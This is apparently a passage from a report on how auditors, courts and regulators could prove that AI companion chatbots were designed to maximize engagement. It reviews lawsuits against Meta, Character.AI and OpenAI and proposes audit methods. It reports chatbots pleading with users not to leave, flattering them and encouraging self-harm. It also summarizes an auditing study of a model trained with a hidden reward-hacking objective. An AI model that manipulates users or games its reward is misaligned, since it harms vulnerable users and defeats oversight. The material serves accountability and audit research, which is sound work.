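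Auditors still need to measure the users themselves. Urine samples did more to discredit the "light" cigarette than any improvement to the smoking machine, because they measured what reached the smoker. For chatbots, the nearest equivalents are usage logs and randomized breaks from use, which an outside auditor can combine with simulated use. If an app produces more pleading messages for heavy users, and those users report failed attempts to cut down, the two findings support each other.

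Combining chatbot tests with measurements on people can provide good evidence of effect. Only the measurements on people can show harm, because a manipulative reply that everyone ignores does little damage. Neither method can do much to show whether the behavior was designed. An auditor can show that an app singles out lonely users, that a rival's app does not, and that the behavior began with a particular update. These facts narrow the possible explanations, but the behavior could still be either an accident of training or a deliberate choice.

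An outside test cannot establish what a company knew beforehand. But if an auditor sends the company the transcripts and the behavior continues through the next several updates, the company can no longer say it was unaware. The auditor should therefore keep dated copies of the transcripts and the cover letter.

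## What court cases over social media and chatbots have uncovered

Learning what a company knew before an auditor warned it requires access to the company's files. In the United States, the people most likely to get that access are plaintiffs whose lawsuits survive the first attempt to dismiss them. Social media lawsuits have uncovered internal research and candid messages between staff, while chatbot lawsuits have so far uncovered many disturbing conversations but very little about how companies designed the products.

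### Suing over design instead of content

Section 230 of the 1996 Communications Decency Act, a federal law, shields online platforms from liability for what their users post. A parent who sues Instagram over a stranger's post will probably lose. Plaintiffs in the social media cases have therefore challenged features that the companies built themselves, such as autoplay and endless feeds, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026).

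What plaintiffs sue over determines which documents they can demand, because discovery covers only material that bears on a claim or a defence. In a suit over one post, the relevant documents concern the post and how moderators handled it, while in a suit over autoplay they include the tests engineers ran before releasing it, the metrics they hoped to raise, and any alternatives they rejected. A plaintiff who alleges negligence must also show that the company ignored a risk it knew or should have known about, so its research on users is relevant too.

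Design is hard to separate from content in practice, because autoplay holds people's attention only if the content is worth playing. During the first trial in Los Angeles, the defendants repeatedly objected that questions were straying into content.

### Meta's deactivation study

In November 2025, school districts and other plaintiffs filed a brief in federal court in California that quoted Meta's internal records. It described a study from around 2020, called Project Mercury, in which Meta and the survey firm Nielsen had people stop using Facebook for a week. According to the plaintiffs, those who stopped reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. Meta then ended the project and did not publish the result.

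The brief also quoted a staff researcher who wrote that the study did show a "causal impact on social comparison". It quoted another employee who worried that keeping quiet would make Meta look like the tobacco companies, which had known from their own research that cigarettes were bad and "then [kept] that info to themselves".

When the brief became public, the documents it quoted were still sealed. The quotations are probably accurate, because Meta had the originals and could have exposed a false one. But the plaintiffs' lawyers chose what to quote, and the claim that Meta suppressed the study is their account of why it ended.

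Meta said it stopped because the method was flawed. It described the study as a pilot in which only people who already believed Facebook was bad for them felt better without it. This concern is reasonable because participants know they are taking a break from Facebook, and people who expect to feel better often report that they do. The trial in which people gave up ChatGPT for two weeks has the same weakness. But people who think Facebook is bad for them may also be right. Meta could test part of its explanation by having another group take a break from something else they consider bad for them.

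Academic experiments had also found that breaks from Facebook slightly improved well-being, so the result of Meta's pilot was not unique and is harder to dismiss as meaningless. Project Mercury is fairly good evidence that Meta's researchers knew of a possible harm, and modest evidence that the harm was real. It provides no evidence about whether anyone designed Facebook to cause that harm.

### Staff remarks about drugs and addiction

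The same brief quoted a chat in which one Meta researcher called Instagram "a drug" and another replied, "We're basically pushers." These widely reported lines are weaker evidence than they sound, because the researchers were joking among themselves and nothing in the exchange connects the comparison to a product decision. By contrast, the Philip Morris note about the minimum nicotine needed to keep a smoker "hooked" described a research objective. Meta responded that the brief relied on cherry-picked quotes.

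A Meta employee observed in a message that nobody wakes up wanting to open Instagram as many times as possible that day, and added that this was "exactly what our product teams are trying to do". This message is more useful than more colorful ones because the employee contrasts a measure of engagement with what users would choose for themselves, and says the product teams were pursuing that measure. An investigator would still need the teams' written targets to confirm this.

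Meta had also studied addiction directly. According to the plaintiffs, a 2018 survey of 20,000 American Facebook users found that 55 percent had mild signs of problematic use and 3.1 percent had severe ones. When the company's researchers published work based on the survey the next year, they gave 3.1 percent as an upper estimate of problematic use and left out the 55 percent.

A strict threshold is defensible, because a survey that counted every mild regret would make most hobbies look like addictions. But outside readers could not have known from the published paper how many people fell just short of the threshold. Auditors can often check for this kind of omission, without anyone admitting a motive, by asking for the full table of results behind a published figure.

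### Verdicts and settlements

In March 2026, a jury reached the first verdict in the Los Angeles cases. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman known in court as KGM, said she had become addicted to social media as a child and that the addiction had worsened her mental health. After a five-week trial, the jury found that negligence by Meta and by YouTube, which Google owns, was a substantial factor in harming her. It awarded $3 million and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages. TikTok and Snap, the owner of Snapchat, had settled before the trial.

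Judge Carolyn Kuhl refused in June to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. Meta filed a notice of appeal in July, and Google said YouTube would also appeal. Meta responded publicly that teen mental health is "profoundly complex and cannot be linked to a single app".

Negligence does not require intent, so the main finding could apply to a careless company or to one that set out to hook children. The punitive damages imply more, because California allows them only on clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud. Malice can include consciously disregarding people's safety. The verdict therefore supports the claim that the features harmed one person and, less directly, the claim that the company knew of the risk. It cannot show how often the same features harm other users.

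A day earlier, a New Mexico jury had sided with the state in a case over children's safety and mental health on Meta's platforms. It set a penalty of $375 million, and Meta said it would appeal. In October, a New Mexico judge ordered the company to pay a $25 billion penalty after a jury found that it had misled Facebook users about data privacy and its handling of hate speech, according to Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026). That judgment was for deception and did not find that Meta's products are compulsive.

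Few of the other test cases have reached a jury. The next two teenagers chosen for trial in Los Angeles settled or dropped their claims, and the first school district chosen for trial settled with every company. In August, Meta settled with nearly every state. The second Los Angeles trial was to test the claims of S.J., aged 16, and K.D.B., aged 18, who said they had used YouTube from as early as age 3 and the other platforms from about 9. Meta settled with S.J. days before the trial and with K.D.B. on October 30, two days after jury selection began. TikTok and YouTube had settled earlier, leaving Snap as the only defendant.

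The companies have a strong reason to settle. Thousands of suits are pending, and a thousand similar verdicts at $6 million each would cost $6 billion. Plaintiffs have reasons too, since an appeal can take years and a jury may not believe them. But every settlement before trial removes a chance to show internal records in open court.

### Meta's romantic chatbots

The clearest internal messages about AI companions came from New Mexico's case against Meta. In January 2026, before the trial, the state released emails and messages it had obtained in discovery. They show that members of Meta's safety staff objected to romantic chatbot characters in early 2024. The head of child safety policy wrote that it was neither advisable nor defensible to offer adults romantic characters who were under 18. Another senior safety official agreed, saying that such characters sexualized minors.

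According to notes of a February 2024 meeting, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wanted less restrictive rules than staff had proposed, with more emphasis on choice. In a later message, an employee wrote that the safety team had pushed for a parental control to switch the chatbots off, but that managers had refused, citing a decision by Zuckerberg.

New Mexico's attorney general described this as Zuckerberg overruling the safety staff. The published messages only partly support that description. They were other people's accounts of what Zuckerberg thought, and they also recorded a view that the chatbots should not have explicit conversations with younger teenagers. Meta said the state had selected documents to give an inaccurate picture.

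These design records show employees identifying a risk, proposing a control and losing the argument. But they concern sexual content and the protection of minors, and contain little about whether Meta trained the characters to prolong conversations.

In August 2025, Reuters published parts of Meta's internal rules for its chatbots, which it had obtained through a leak rather than a lawsuit. The rules had allowed romantic or sensual conversations with children. Meta confirmed the document was authentic and said it had removed those passages. A written rule that a company has authenticated is more direct evidence than a remark in a chat because it needs much less interpretation.

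### The Setzer case

The lawsuit that drew most attention to AI companions ended without a public account of how the product worked. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. She alleged that the app had caused his death. The suit also named Google and Character Technologies' founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas (not the De Freitas who studies companion apps).

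*ai chatbot lawsuits* (Moen, 2026), a summary of the court dockets by an app maker, describes what happened next. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the claims to proceed to discovery. In January 2026, the parties told the court they had agreed to settle. Garcia formally dismissed the case on October 15, and the terms do not appear on the docket. Three other families' suits against the company ended the same month, at least some through a wider settlement with numerous claimants.

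The parties had about seven months for discovery before they announced their agreement. No jury saw anything Garcia's lawyers may have learned about training or engagement targets. The public has only Garcia's allegations, some of Sewell's conversations and one preliminary ruling.

### Kentucky's complaint against Character.AI

Kentucky sued Character Technologies and its founders in January 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026) describes the suit as the first by a state over an AI chatbot. The state alleges that the company designed its characters "to entice children in a manner that prioritizes engagement over child wellbeing". If Kentucky had company records showing such a choice, its complaint would be a natural place to quote them.

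The January version of the Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that Character.AI tracked use by age group, including declared minors and children under 13, and created new characters in response to demand and market trends to draw people to the app and keep them there. It also alleges that users spent more than 2 billion minutes a month talking to chatbots, a figure the state took from a magazine. If the company's 20 million monthly users account for all of those minutes, each averages about 100 minutes a month, far less than the average of up to 93 minutes a day cited in Public Citizen's report. The two figures may count different groups of users, and an auditor would need the company's own logs to reconcile them.

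Much of Kentucky's case about what the founders knew rests on their public statements. Shazeer told an interviewer in 2023 that large companies worried about launching products that "can say anything", and that a startup could move faster. He and De Freitas had both worked on LaMDA, a Google chatbot, and a 2022 paper on it described safety work still to be done. These statements are decent evidence that the founders knew such a chatbot could behave unpredictably, but they do not show that either founder knew it would cause compulsive use, let alone that they trained it to.

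Kentucky's January complaint against Character.AI had long passages blacked out. On October 7, the state's attorney general, Russell Coleman, filed an unredacted version. *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, Kentucky alleges* (Horwitz, 2026) describes exchanges the state had uncovered. In one, a chatbot insulted a user who was unhappy with their appearance and recommended a dangerous diet. In others, chatbots encouraged self-harm. The filing also quoted an email in which a user reported an abusive chatbot to the company's help center in March 2025.

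The company received the email, so it bears on what the company knew from that date. The transcripts show that the product could produce dangerous replies, but not how often it did so, and the circumstances of the conversations are unclear. A frightened teenager and an investigator trying to provoke a bad answer could have left very similar transcripts. Character.AI has said it prioritizes its users' safety. Google said it had no part in developing Character.AI's products.

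The complaint does appear to draw on at least one set of business records. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that other states later cited the complaint for a count, taken from the company's own records, of more than 21.6 million American accounts. Account numbers show the scale of a product, and a breakdown by age would show that the company knew it had young users, but neither shows what the company trained its model to do.

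### The suits against OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 after their 16-year-old son, Adam, who had confided in ChatGPT for months, died by suicide. Their case also depends heavily on his conversations, but they added two other kinds of evidence. They say OpenAI's automated systems had flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm content. They also compared successive versions of OpenAI's published Model Spec and argued that the company had weakened its instructions on conversations about self-harm in order to keep users engaged.

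The flags could be strong evidence of what the company knew, though an automatic flag that no employee reads is weaker evidence than a warning an employee has seen. The changes to the Model Spec are strong evidence of what the rules were. The parents infer the motive for those changes, but a company might also tell a chatbot to stay in a conversation about suicide because abandoning the person could be worse. A court would need the drafts and the discussion around them to choose between these explanations.

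OpenAI denied responsibility. It said that ChatGPT had urged Adam to seek help more than 100 times, that he had bypassed its safeguards in breach of OpenAI's terms, and that his suicidal thoughts had begun long before he used it. In November 2025, seven more lawsuits alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-4o despite internal warnings that it was sycophantic and manipulative.

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and at least six other states did so on October 14, all under consumer protection law. Moen found no ruling in these suits by October 25, and no court anywhere that had held a chatbot company liable for a death or injury.

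| Case | Main evidence made public | What it shows about design |
|---|---|---|
| New Mexico against Meta | Staff messages about romantic characters | How managers settled a dispute over safeguards |
| Garcia against Character Technologies | Conversations and visible features of the app | Very little |
| Kentucky against Character Technologies | Conversations, a user's email, account numbers, founders' interviews | Little beyond the size of the audience |
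| Raine against OpenAI | Conversations, automatic flags, published rules | What the rules were, but not why they changed |

None of these cases has produced a chatbot company document comparable to Brown & Williamson's handbook for its blenders. The best evidence that a chatbot company trained for engagement still comes from Chai's own paper and from journalists' interviews with OpenAI staff.

A complete chat history records everything the chatbot wrote and when the user tried to leave. Tobacco researchers had no such record of each puff, so they had to estimate what a smoker took in. With both the chat history and a log of which version of the model wrote each reply, auditors could connect a change in design to a change in one person's behavior.

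### Is a chatbot's reply a product or speech?

Kentucky argues that Section 230 cannot protect Character.AI, because the company's own model writes the harmful replies. This is a strong argument, but users complicate it by inventing many of the characters, giving each a name, a description and some sample dialogue. If a character that a user described as jealous begs someone not to leave, the user and the company have both contributed to the reply. An auditor could measure the company's share by comparing how several models respond to the same description.

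Arguing more strongly that a chatbot's words are the company's own makes it easier for the company to claim them as its speech, which the First Amendment protects. In Garcia's case, the defendants argued that the amendment barred every claim. Judge Conway accepted that Character Technologies could invoke its users' right to receive speech. But she wrote that the court was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech, and the case settled without resolving the question.

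The company also argued that the law on defective products did not apply because its app was not a product. Conway held that the app was a product to the extent that Garcia's claims arose from defects in it and not from ideas or expressions within it. The alleged defects included a lack of age checks and of tools for reporting problems.

This distinction works well for a missing age check but poorly for a companion chatbot that responds to a user's goodbye by pleading with them to stay. The manipulation is in the words, so a company can argue that any claim about it is a claim about expression. A plaintiff with the training records could instead challenge settings such as the weight that a reward model gives to return visits, or the step in Chai's app that picked one of four replies. Users never read these settings, which work the same way whatever the conversation is about.

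Plaintiffs need such records most at the start of a case, before they are entitled to them. Garcia reached discovery by pleading defects that anyone could see in the app. A lawyer who suspects engagement optimization may have to do the same, using outside tests to describe the product's behavior and leaving its cause for discovery.

### Causation

A plaintiff with a damning memo still has to connect it to an injury. The companies correctly point out that depression and suicide have many causes. In a case about one person, this defence also makes discovery painful for the family, because the company can ask for medical records and question friends about the person's life. OpenAI reportedly asked the Raines for a list of those who attended Adam's memorial.

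A jury can find a company liable even if its product was not the only cause of harm. In KGM's case, the question was whether the companies' negligence was a substantial factor, so the jury could answer yes while accepting that she had other troubles. But such a verdict is a judgement about one person, made without a control group. A randomized trial can show that a product harms people on average, but it cannot identify which of them would have been well without it.

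Consumer protection suits avoid some of this difficulty. A state that accuses a company of misleading the public can focus on what the company said publicly and what it knew, without proving why a particular teenager became ill. Internal research then matters much as it did in the federal fraud case against the tobacco companies. If a court ever considers OpenAI's public denial that it tries to hold people's attention, the company's A/B test results will be more relevant than any single conversation.

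### How records stay hidden

Most of what plaintiffs obtain never reaches the public. Early in a large case, the judge usually approves a protective order that lets a company mark documents as confidential. The other side's lawyers may use these documents to prepare their case but may not publish them. The order speeds up discovery, because the company does not have to fight over each page before handing it over, and it protects trade secrets and users' privacy. But it can also forbid a lawyer who knows exactly how a product works from telling a regulator or a researcher.

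Documents tend to become public when lawyers attach them to a motion or show them to a jury, because the public then has a stronger claim to see them and a company that wants them sealed has to give the judge a reason. That is why the Project Mercury material appeared in a brief opposing the companies' attempt to end the case before trial. The first documents to become public are therefore the ones a plaintiff found most helpful, and the rest may not be released for a long time.

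Redactions can keep even parts of a complaint from the public for months. Kentucky's unredacted complaint came nine months after its first one, and until then the public could read the state's conclusions without much of the evidence. A settlement can prevent disclosure altogether, because protective orders commonly require the other side to return or destroy confidential documents when a case ends. Minnesota's attorney general avoided this in the state's tobacco case by making publication of the documents a condition of settling. A family with medical bills and a confidential settlement offer is in a much weaker position to insist on publication.

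Companies delete some records before anyone asks for them. In an antitrust case brought by the game company Epic, a federal judge criticized Google for letting employees use chats that vanished after 24 hours, even when they had a duty to preserve evidence. Automatic deletion protects employees and customers if someone steals the data, but it becomes a problem once a company has reason to expect a lawsuit.

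Preserving everything can also put users' privacy at risk. In May 2025, a court hearing copyright claims against OpenAI ordered it to keep conversations that users had deleted, which it would normally have erased within 30 days. The order lasted until September and alarmed people who had thought those conversations were gone. To investigate engagement optimization, a court could often order a company to preserve a narrower set of records, such as test results, model versions, standing instructions and the rules for scoring replies, which need not include users' private conversations.

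### What happens when the company fails

Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on October 12, 2026, five days after Kentucky filed its unredacted complaint. The company had more than $50 million in debt and blamed high development costs, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. A company in this type of bankruptcy can sell its assets to pay its creditors, and Character Technologies' assets included millions of people's private conversations.

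Two days later, 40 attorneys general filed a notice setting out their concerns. States had been investigating Character.AI since Garcia sued and had identified potential violations of consumer protection and privacy law, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). The states feared that a buyer would lift the company's restrictions on what minors could do on the app.

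Constantin (2026) reports in *Character.AI 'promised users they would never sell' data, AGs say* that the sale covered more than 21 million American accounts, including more than 2.1 million belonging to minors. The data included conversations, profiles, IP addresses and risk scores that the company had assigned to flagged users. In some conversations, people had discussed self-harm or eating disorders with characters posing as therapists. By late November, 42 attorneys general were opposing the sale, citing a privacy policy in which the company told users it did not sell personal information for money.

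The company replied that the same policy allowed it to transfer the data, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026). The Justice Department official who oversees bankruptcies asked for an independent privacy ombudsman. The judge encouraged the company to consider one but did not require one.

A newly formed firm called Smirks and Pangs signed a contract on November 16 to buy Character.ai for $10 million. Rijo (2026) reports in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* that the company's promises about user consent and age checks would expire when the sale closed. The contract also required a court order that let the conversations move without anyone's further consent and freed the buyer from liability for earlier interactions with the chatbots.

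At the auction, the price rose to more than $32 million. Disney agreed to pay another $20 million, mainly for a license to some of the technology and for certain legal claims. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company said Smirks and Pangs would keep the service running so users could continue their conversations, and denied selling data to a data buyer. It also said no accounts or data of users under 18 would transfer. The court is due to consider both sales on December 7 and 8, and the company expects to close them around December 31.

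Keeping children's conversations from the buyer clearly protects their privacy. But those conversations are also evidence about the users at the center of the lawsuits, and if the company erased them, nobody could later establish how the chatbots had treated children. A court could instead order a neutral custodian to hold a sealed copy for a fixed period and release parts of it only to investigators who have a judge's permission.

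The risk scores should be treated with the same care. If they measured how likely someone was to come to harm, an auditor could check whether the app kept sending notifications to people it had marked as vulnerable. The auditor would need the scores, notification logs and dates to be kept together, which is unlikely if different parties end up with different pieces.

Design records face a different risk from conversations, because a buyer may not keep them. A buyer has a commercial reason to keep the chats, since users want their characters to remember them, but much less reason to maintain old experiments, abandoned reward models or the messages of employees who have left. Jones (2026) argues in *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* that the court should pause the sale until it knows how the company built its models and what data it used. That inquiry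 would be easier before the sale, while the staff who understand the files still work there.

An investigation can continue after a company files for bankruptcy. The filing generally halts private suits against the company, but states can usually continue cases that enforce their laws, even if they cannot freely collect the money they win. Kentucky has also sued the two founders, who did not file for bankruptcy with the company. The state's lawyers could still seek documents from them, from the buyer or from Google, which licensed Character.AI's technology in 2024 and hired the founders back.

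Mallinckrodt, an opioid manufacturer that went bankrupt in 2020, agreed to release more than a million documents, which researchers can now read in the opioid collection at UCSF and Johns Hopkins. In Character.AI's case, the states' public demands have centered on privacy, age checks and child safety. The states could also follow the Mallinckrodt precedent and ask the judge to have the company's test results, training settings and internal messages copied to a public university before the sale closes.

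## What an auditor inside the company could examine

An auditor can examine a company's test results, training settings and internal messages without waiting for a bankruptcy or a lawsuit. A court, a regulator or the company itself can bring in an auditor with access to the company's staff, systems, data and design records. The auditor can then trace a chatbot's behavior to the decisions behind it, and use the company's own tools to check whether a different decision would have changed that behavior.

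### Five kinds of design record

Each kind of record that helped prove intent in the tobacco cases has a counterpart at a chatbot company.

| Tobacco record | AI counterpart | Evidence of optimization against user interest | Innocent explanation to rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specifications, such as the list of brands containing Y-1 | Reward specifications and instructions to raters | The company keeps rewarding return visits after staff connect the reward to flattery or pleading | Return visits stood in for quality, and staff had no better measure |
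| Dose-response experiments | A/B test logs | The company releases a version that raised use, although the same test found more regret | The rise in regret was within the margin of error, or the version fixed something more serious |
| Brown & Williamson's study of Marlboro | Comparisons with rival models | Staff credit a rival's retention to emotional pressure and set out to copy it | Staff copied a feature that users value, such as memory |
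| Sales forecasts and targets | Growth targets and bonuses | Managers cite a target for daily users when they reject a safeguard | The target was routine and affected no design choice |
| Memos about nicotine research | Risk reviews | A review predicts compulsive use and proposes a cheap fix, and the company releases the product without it | Reviewers list every remote risk, or the fix would have caused other harm |

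An auditor could easily overlook the instructions given to raters, the people who compare a chatbot's replies. If those instructions favor replies that keep the conversation going, training rewards engagement even when the code contains no engagement term. But an instruction to prefer "engaging" replies may only mean lively ones, so the auditor should also read the worked examples that raters received and any corrections to their scores.

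These records become much stronger evidence when an auditor can use their dates to put events in order. Suppose a risk reviewer warns that version 14 of a chatbot discourages people from leaving. The test log shows that version 14 raised return visits, and the release log shows that every user received it two days after the review. Together these records show that someone at the company knew of the problem before the release. The auditor would still have to find out whether the person who approved the release had read the review.

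The auditor should choose which experiments to examine. If the company is asked for its "relevant" tests, its employees must decide which ones qualify, and even an honest employee may leave out an awkward one. The auditor can instead ask for the complete index of experiments and draw a random sample. If 5 percent of experiments contain a problem, a sample of 60 has about a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them. Gaps in the index may also be a sign that tests were deleted.

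### Removing the engagement signal

If the records show that a company's reward included engagement (the term e in r = q + λe), the auditor needs to find out whether this term changed what the chatbot does, and can do so by removing it.

The cheaper way is to rescore replies without retraining the model:

1. Collect conversations in which engagement and user interest are likely to conflict, such as goodbyes, late-night sessions and messages from distressed people.
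2. Have the chatbot write several possible replies to each.
3. Score every reply twice, once with the full reward and once with λ set to 0.
4. Give the winning replies to people who don't know which score chose them, and ask whether each reply pressures the user to stay.

Suppose an auditor tests 1,000 goodbyes. Selecting replies by the full reward produces a pressuring reply in 180 of them, and selecting by the reward without its engagement term does so in 60. Removing the term replaces a pressuring reply with an ordinary one 135 times and does the reverse 15 times. The net difference is 12 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 2. Because the two rewards differ only in the engagement term, that term must cause the difference in the selected replies.

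Rescoring works well for an app like Chai's, which generates several replies and sends the one with the highest score. It can miss much of the reward's effect on a chatbot that was trained with that reward. If months of training have taught a model to plead, all its candidate replies may plead, in which case a different score would still select a pleading reply.

To measure the full effect of the engagement signal, the auditor needs the company's engineers to repeat part of the training. The company normally saves copies of a model at different stages, so the engineers can start from one saved before the reward training began. They train one copy with the signal and another without it, keeping everything else the same. They should do this several times, because even runs with identical settings can differ by chance.

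Suppose three runs with the signal produce pressuring replies after 17, 19 and 21 percent of goodbyes, and three runs without it produce them after 7, 8 and 12 percent. If the signal had no effect, the three runs with it would have the three highest rates only one time in 20. This is reasonable evidence that the signal increases pressuring replies, and more runs would strengthen it.

Removing a term also changes the overall size of the reward, which can itself affect training. To check for this, the auditor can train another copy with the engagement scores shuffled among the replies, so the numbers stay the same but no longer match the replies they came from. If this copy behaves like the one trained without the engagement term, the information in the scores probably caused the change in behavior.

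Engagement may enter training through more than one signal, which makes the audit harder. Suppose a company rewards both return visits and thumbs-up ratings, and either is enough to teach the model to flatter. Removing either one alone would not stop the flattery, so an auditor who tested them separately might wrongly clear both. With three suspect signals, a thorough auditor would test all eight combinations of on and off. OpenAI attributed the sycophancy of its GPT-4o update to a combination of changes, which is a reason to test signals together.

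Training a leading model several times in each of eight ways would be very expensive, so the auditor could use a smaller model from the same family and then confirm the most important result on the full-sized one. Williams and colleagues found that small models can reveal this kind of problem. But finding no problem in a small model would be weak evidence that a larger one has none, because the larger model may be better at recognizing vulnerable users.

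The company may have had a good reason to include the engagement signal. If the chatbot trained without it is abrupt with grieving users or leaves tasks unfinished, the signal was partly measuring quality. The auditor should compare how helpful the two versions are and how much they pressure people. To learn whether the difference affects users' lives, the auditor would have to give each version to randomly chosen volunteers and measure their use, regret and well-being.

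### Inferring priorities from launch decisions

An auditor cannot use retraining to detect whether a company leaves engagement out of its rewards but picks whichever finished model brings the most people back. For that, the auditor needs the history of launch decisions. When a change improves one thing and worsens another, the company has to decide which matters more, and its decision reveals its priorities. Chu and colleagues used similar reasoning to infer a chatbot's preferences from its replies.

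Let x be the change in the share of users still active after 30 days. Let y be the change in the share who say a week later that they are glad of the time they spent, which serves here as a rough measure of well-being. Both are in percentage points. Suppose the company launches a change whenever

x + wy > 0

The weight w is the amount of retention the company would give up to gain one point of well-being. These six decisions are invented:

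| Change | Retention (x) | Well-being (y) | Decision | What it implies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: faster replies | +1.0 | +0.5 | Launched | Nothing, if w is positive |
| B: warmer personality | +2.0 | −1.0 | Launched | w < 2 |
| C: messages after a day's absence | +1.2 | −2.0 | Launched | w < 0.6 |
| D: pleading goodbyes | +0.3 | −1.5 | Rejected | w > 0.2 |
| E: reminders to take a break | −0.5 | +1.0 | Rejected | w < 0.5 |
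| F: an easy way to mute notifications | −0.2 | +2.0 | Launched | w > 0.1 |

For example, the company launched C, so 1.2 − 2w must be greater than 0, and w must be below 0.6. D and E give the narrowest limits, with w between 0.2 and 0.5. The company therefore acts as if one point of retention is worth between two and five points of well-being. Someone who looked only at D and F would have concluded that the company protected its users.

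The auditor then has to check whether the company had other reasons for the decisions that matter most. If it rejected the break reminders because they crashed older phones, E is no longer informative and the upper limit rises to 0.6. If the company also launched C to meet a legal deadline, the limit rises to 2, and little evidence remains that it undervalues well-being.

Real decisions would not fit a single weight so neatly. With a few hundred of them, the auditor could estimate the probability of a launch as

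P(launch) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + bx + cy))

Here e is the mathematical constant (about 2.718), not engagement, and a is the company's general readiness to launch. The ratio c/b estimates w. The formula can also include terms for cost, revenue and safety.

Managers who care about their users could still produce a low estimate. Return visits are easy to count, while a survey about well-being may be noisy, and a sensible manager gives less weight to a noisy number. The launch history also leaves out ideas that staff dropped before testing. If designers never propose pleading goodbyes because they find them distasteful, the company will look worse in this analysis than it is.

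There is no correct value of w, but an auditor can compare the estimate with the company's public statements. A company that says it doesn't try to hold people's attention should sometimes accept lower retention to make users better off. The auditor can also compare estimates from different periods. If w falls from 1.5 to 0.3 in the year after managers' bonuses start to depend on daily users, the bonuses are a likely cause.

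An auditor needs many decisions to calculate w, the weight a company gives to well-being, because a single decision can have more than one explanation. OpenAI released HH, the sycophantic GPT-4o update, despite a warning from staff. Its managers may have given well-being little weight, or they may have thought the warning was mistaken. If a company never measures well-being, an auditor cannot calculate w at all. Such a company may be innocent of knowingly trading well-being for retention, but only because it never collected the data that would have shown the trade.

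### How much difference access makes

In 2025 Anthropic tested whether auditors could find a hidden objective in a language model, as Marks, Treutlein and colleagues describe in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. The researchers gave the model documents describing supposed quirks of reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, and then trained it to exploit some of them. The model also exploited quirks that its training had never rewarded it for exploiting. Its hidden objective was to do whatever it believed reward models would score highly.

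Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three could examine its internal workings and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send the model messages and read its replies, and did not find the objective.

Four teams are too few to measure the value of access precisely, and the teams may have differed in skill. The training data also included documents about the quirks the model had learned to exploit, and a real company's data is unlikely to be so revealing. Even so, the result is encouraging for inside audits, because the planted objective resembles that of a chatbot that has learned to flatter the people who rate it.

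METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed part of Anthropic's own assessment of the risks from its models. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* drew on material that Anthropic had not published. Anthropic had argued that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development, and METR judged that Anthropic's report did not adequately support this conclusion. METR (2026) published both the original and an updated version of its review, with an appendix on how it did the review.

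METR's review shows that a reviewer can use confidential material and still publish a critical verdict, although the review did not concern engagement. Anthropic gave METR the material voluntarily, and a company with more to hide might not.

### The Meta consent judgment

Meta's settlement with the states requires it to let an auditor into the company. The settlement is a consent judgment, which a court enters as its own order and can enforce. The Oregon Department of Justice's *Joint Motion to Enter Consent Judgment* (2026) describes more than two years of negotiations involving lawyers and technical experts. The parties reached a deal on August 26, 2026, eight days after the trial began.

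Bansal and Hendrix's *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (2026) reports that Meta denied the allegations and agreed to guaranteed payments of $12 billion. Meta would owe roughly $5 billion more if TikTok, YouTube and Snap became bound by equivalent rules. A separate agreement with Texas brings the potential total to about $18 billion, according to AEI's *Meta’s Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026). PPC Land reports that the first payment was due by September 26, with others to follow each January.

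The Center for Digital Democracy, an advocacy group, calculates that $17 billion over ten years comes to about ten days of Meta's profit each year. Meta could treat that as a cost of doing business, so the agreement's effect on its behavior depends heavily on the agreement's rules and on who checks that Meta follows them.

The main terms of the audit come from Bansal and Hendrix, JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) and Gioino's *Meta's $18 billion settlement leaves out the child protections* (2026).

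| Question | Terms |
|---|---|
| Who picks the auditor? | Meta and a bipartisan committee of up to six attorneys general's offices, by mutual approval |
| What may the auditor see? | Staff, systems, data, and internal documents and messages needed to check compliance, except legally privileged material |
| How long does it last? | Five years of auditing, while most of Meta's obligations last ten |
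| Must Meta take the advice? | No, but if the auditor finds a "material weakness", Meta must draw up a plan to correct it |
| What becomes public? | Summaries of the findings |

Swift (2026) reports that Meta whistleblowers and others consider the auditor a key but imperfect element of the deal. The auditor's advice is "non-binding", but it carries some weight because the auditor can take concerns directly to the states' committee, which can take Meta back to court to have the judgment enforced. After five years, however, the states will have to enforce the remaining obligations without this auditor's reports.

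### Disagreements about the auditor's job

Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a nonprofit, told Bansal and Hendrix that the states would apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential. JURIST reports that there will be public summaries. The full reports could be confidential even if summaries are public, and Allen's complaint about confidentiality would still apply, because parents who read a summary cannot check the data or draw their own conclusions from it.

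In the discussion *Assessing the Landmark Meta Settlement* (Hendrix, 2026), Emory University law professor Matthew Lawrence said the agreement contained "no actual monitoring of internal data that I can see", though he stressed that this was an early reaction after an hour with the text. The passage that Bansal and Hendrix quote does give the auditor access to "raw data; aggregated data; information; internal documents and communications", for the purpose of evaluating whether Meta has carried out the agreed measures. Access for checking compliance does not address Lawrence's other objection, that the agreement required no real disclosure of harm.

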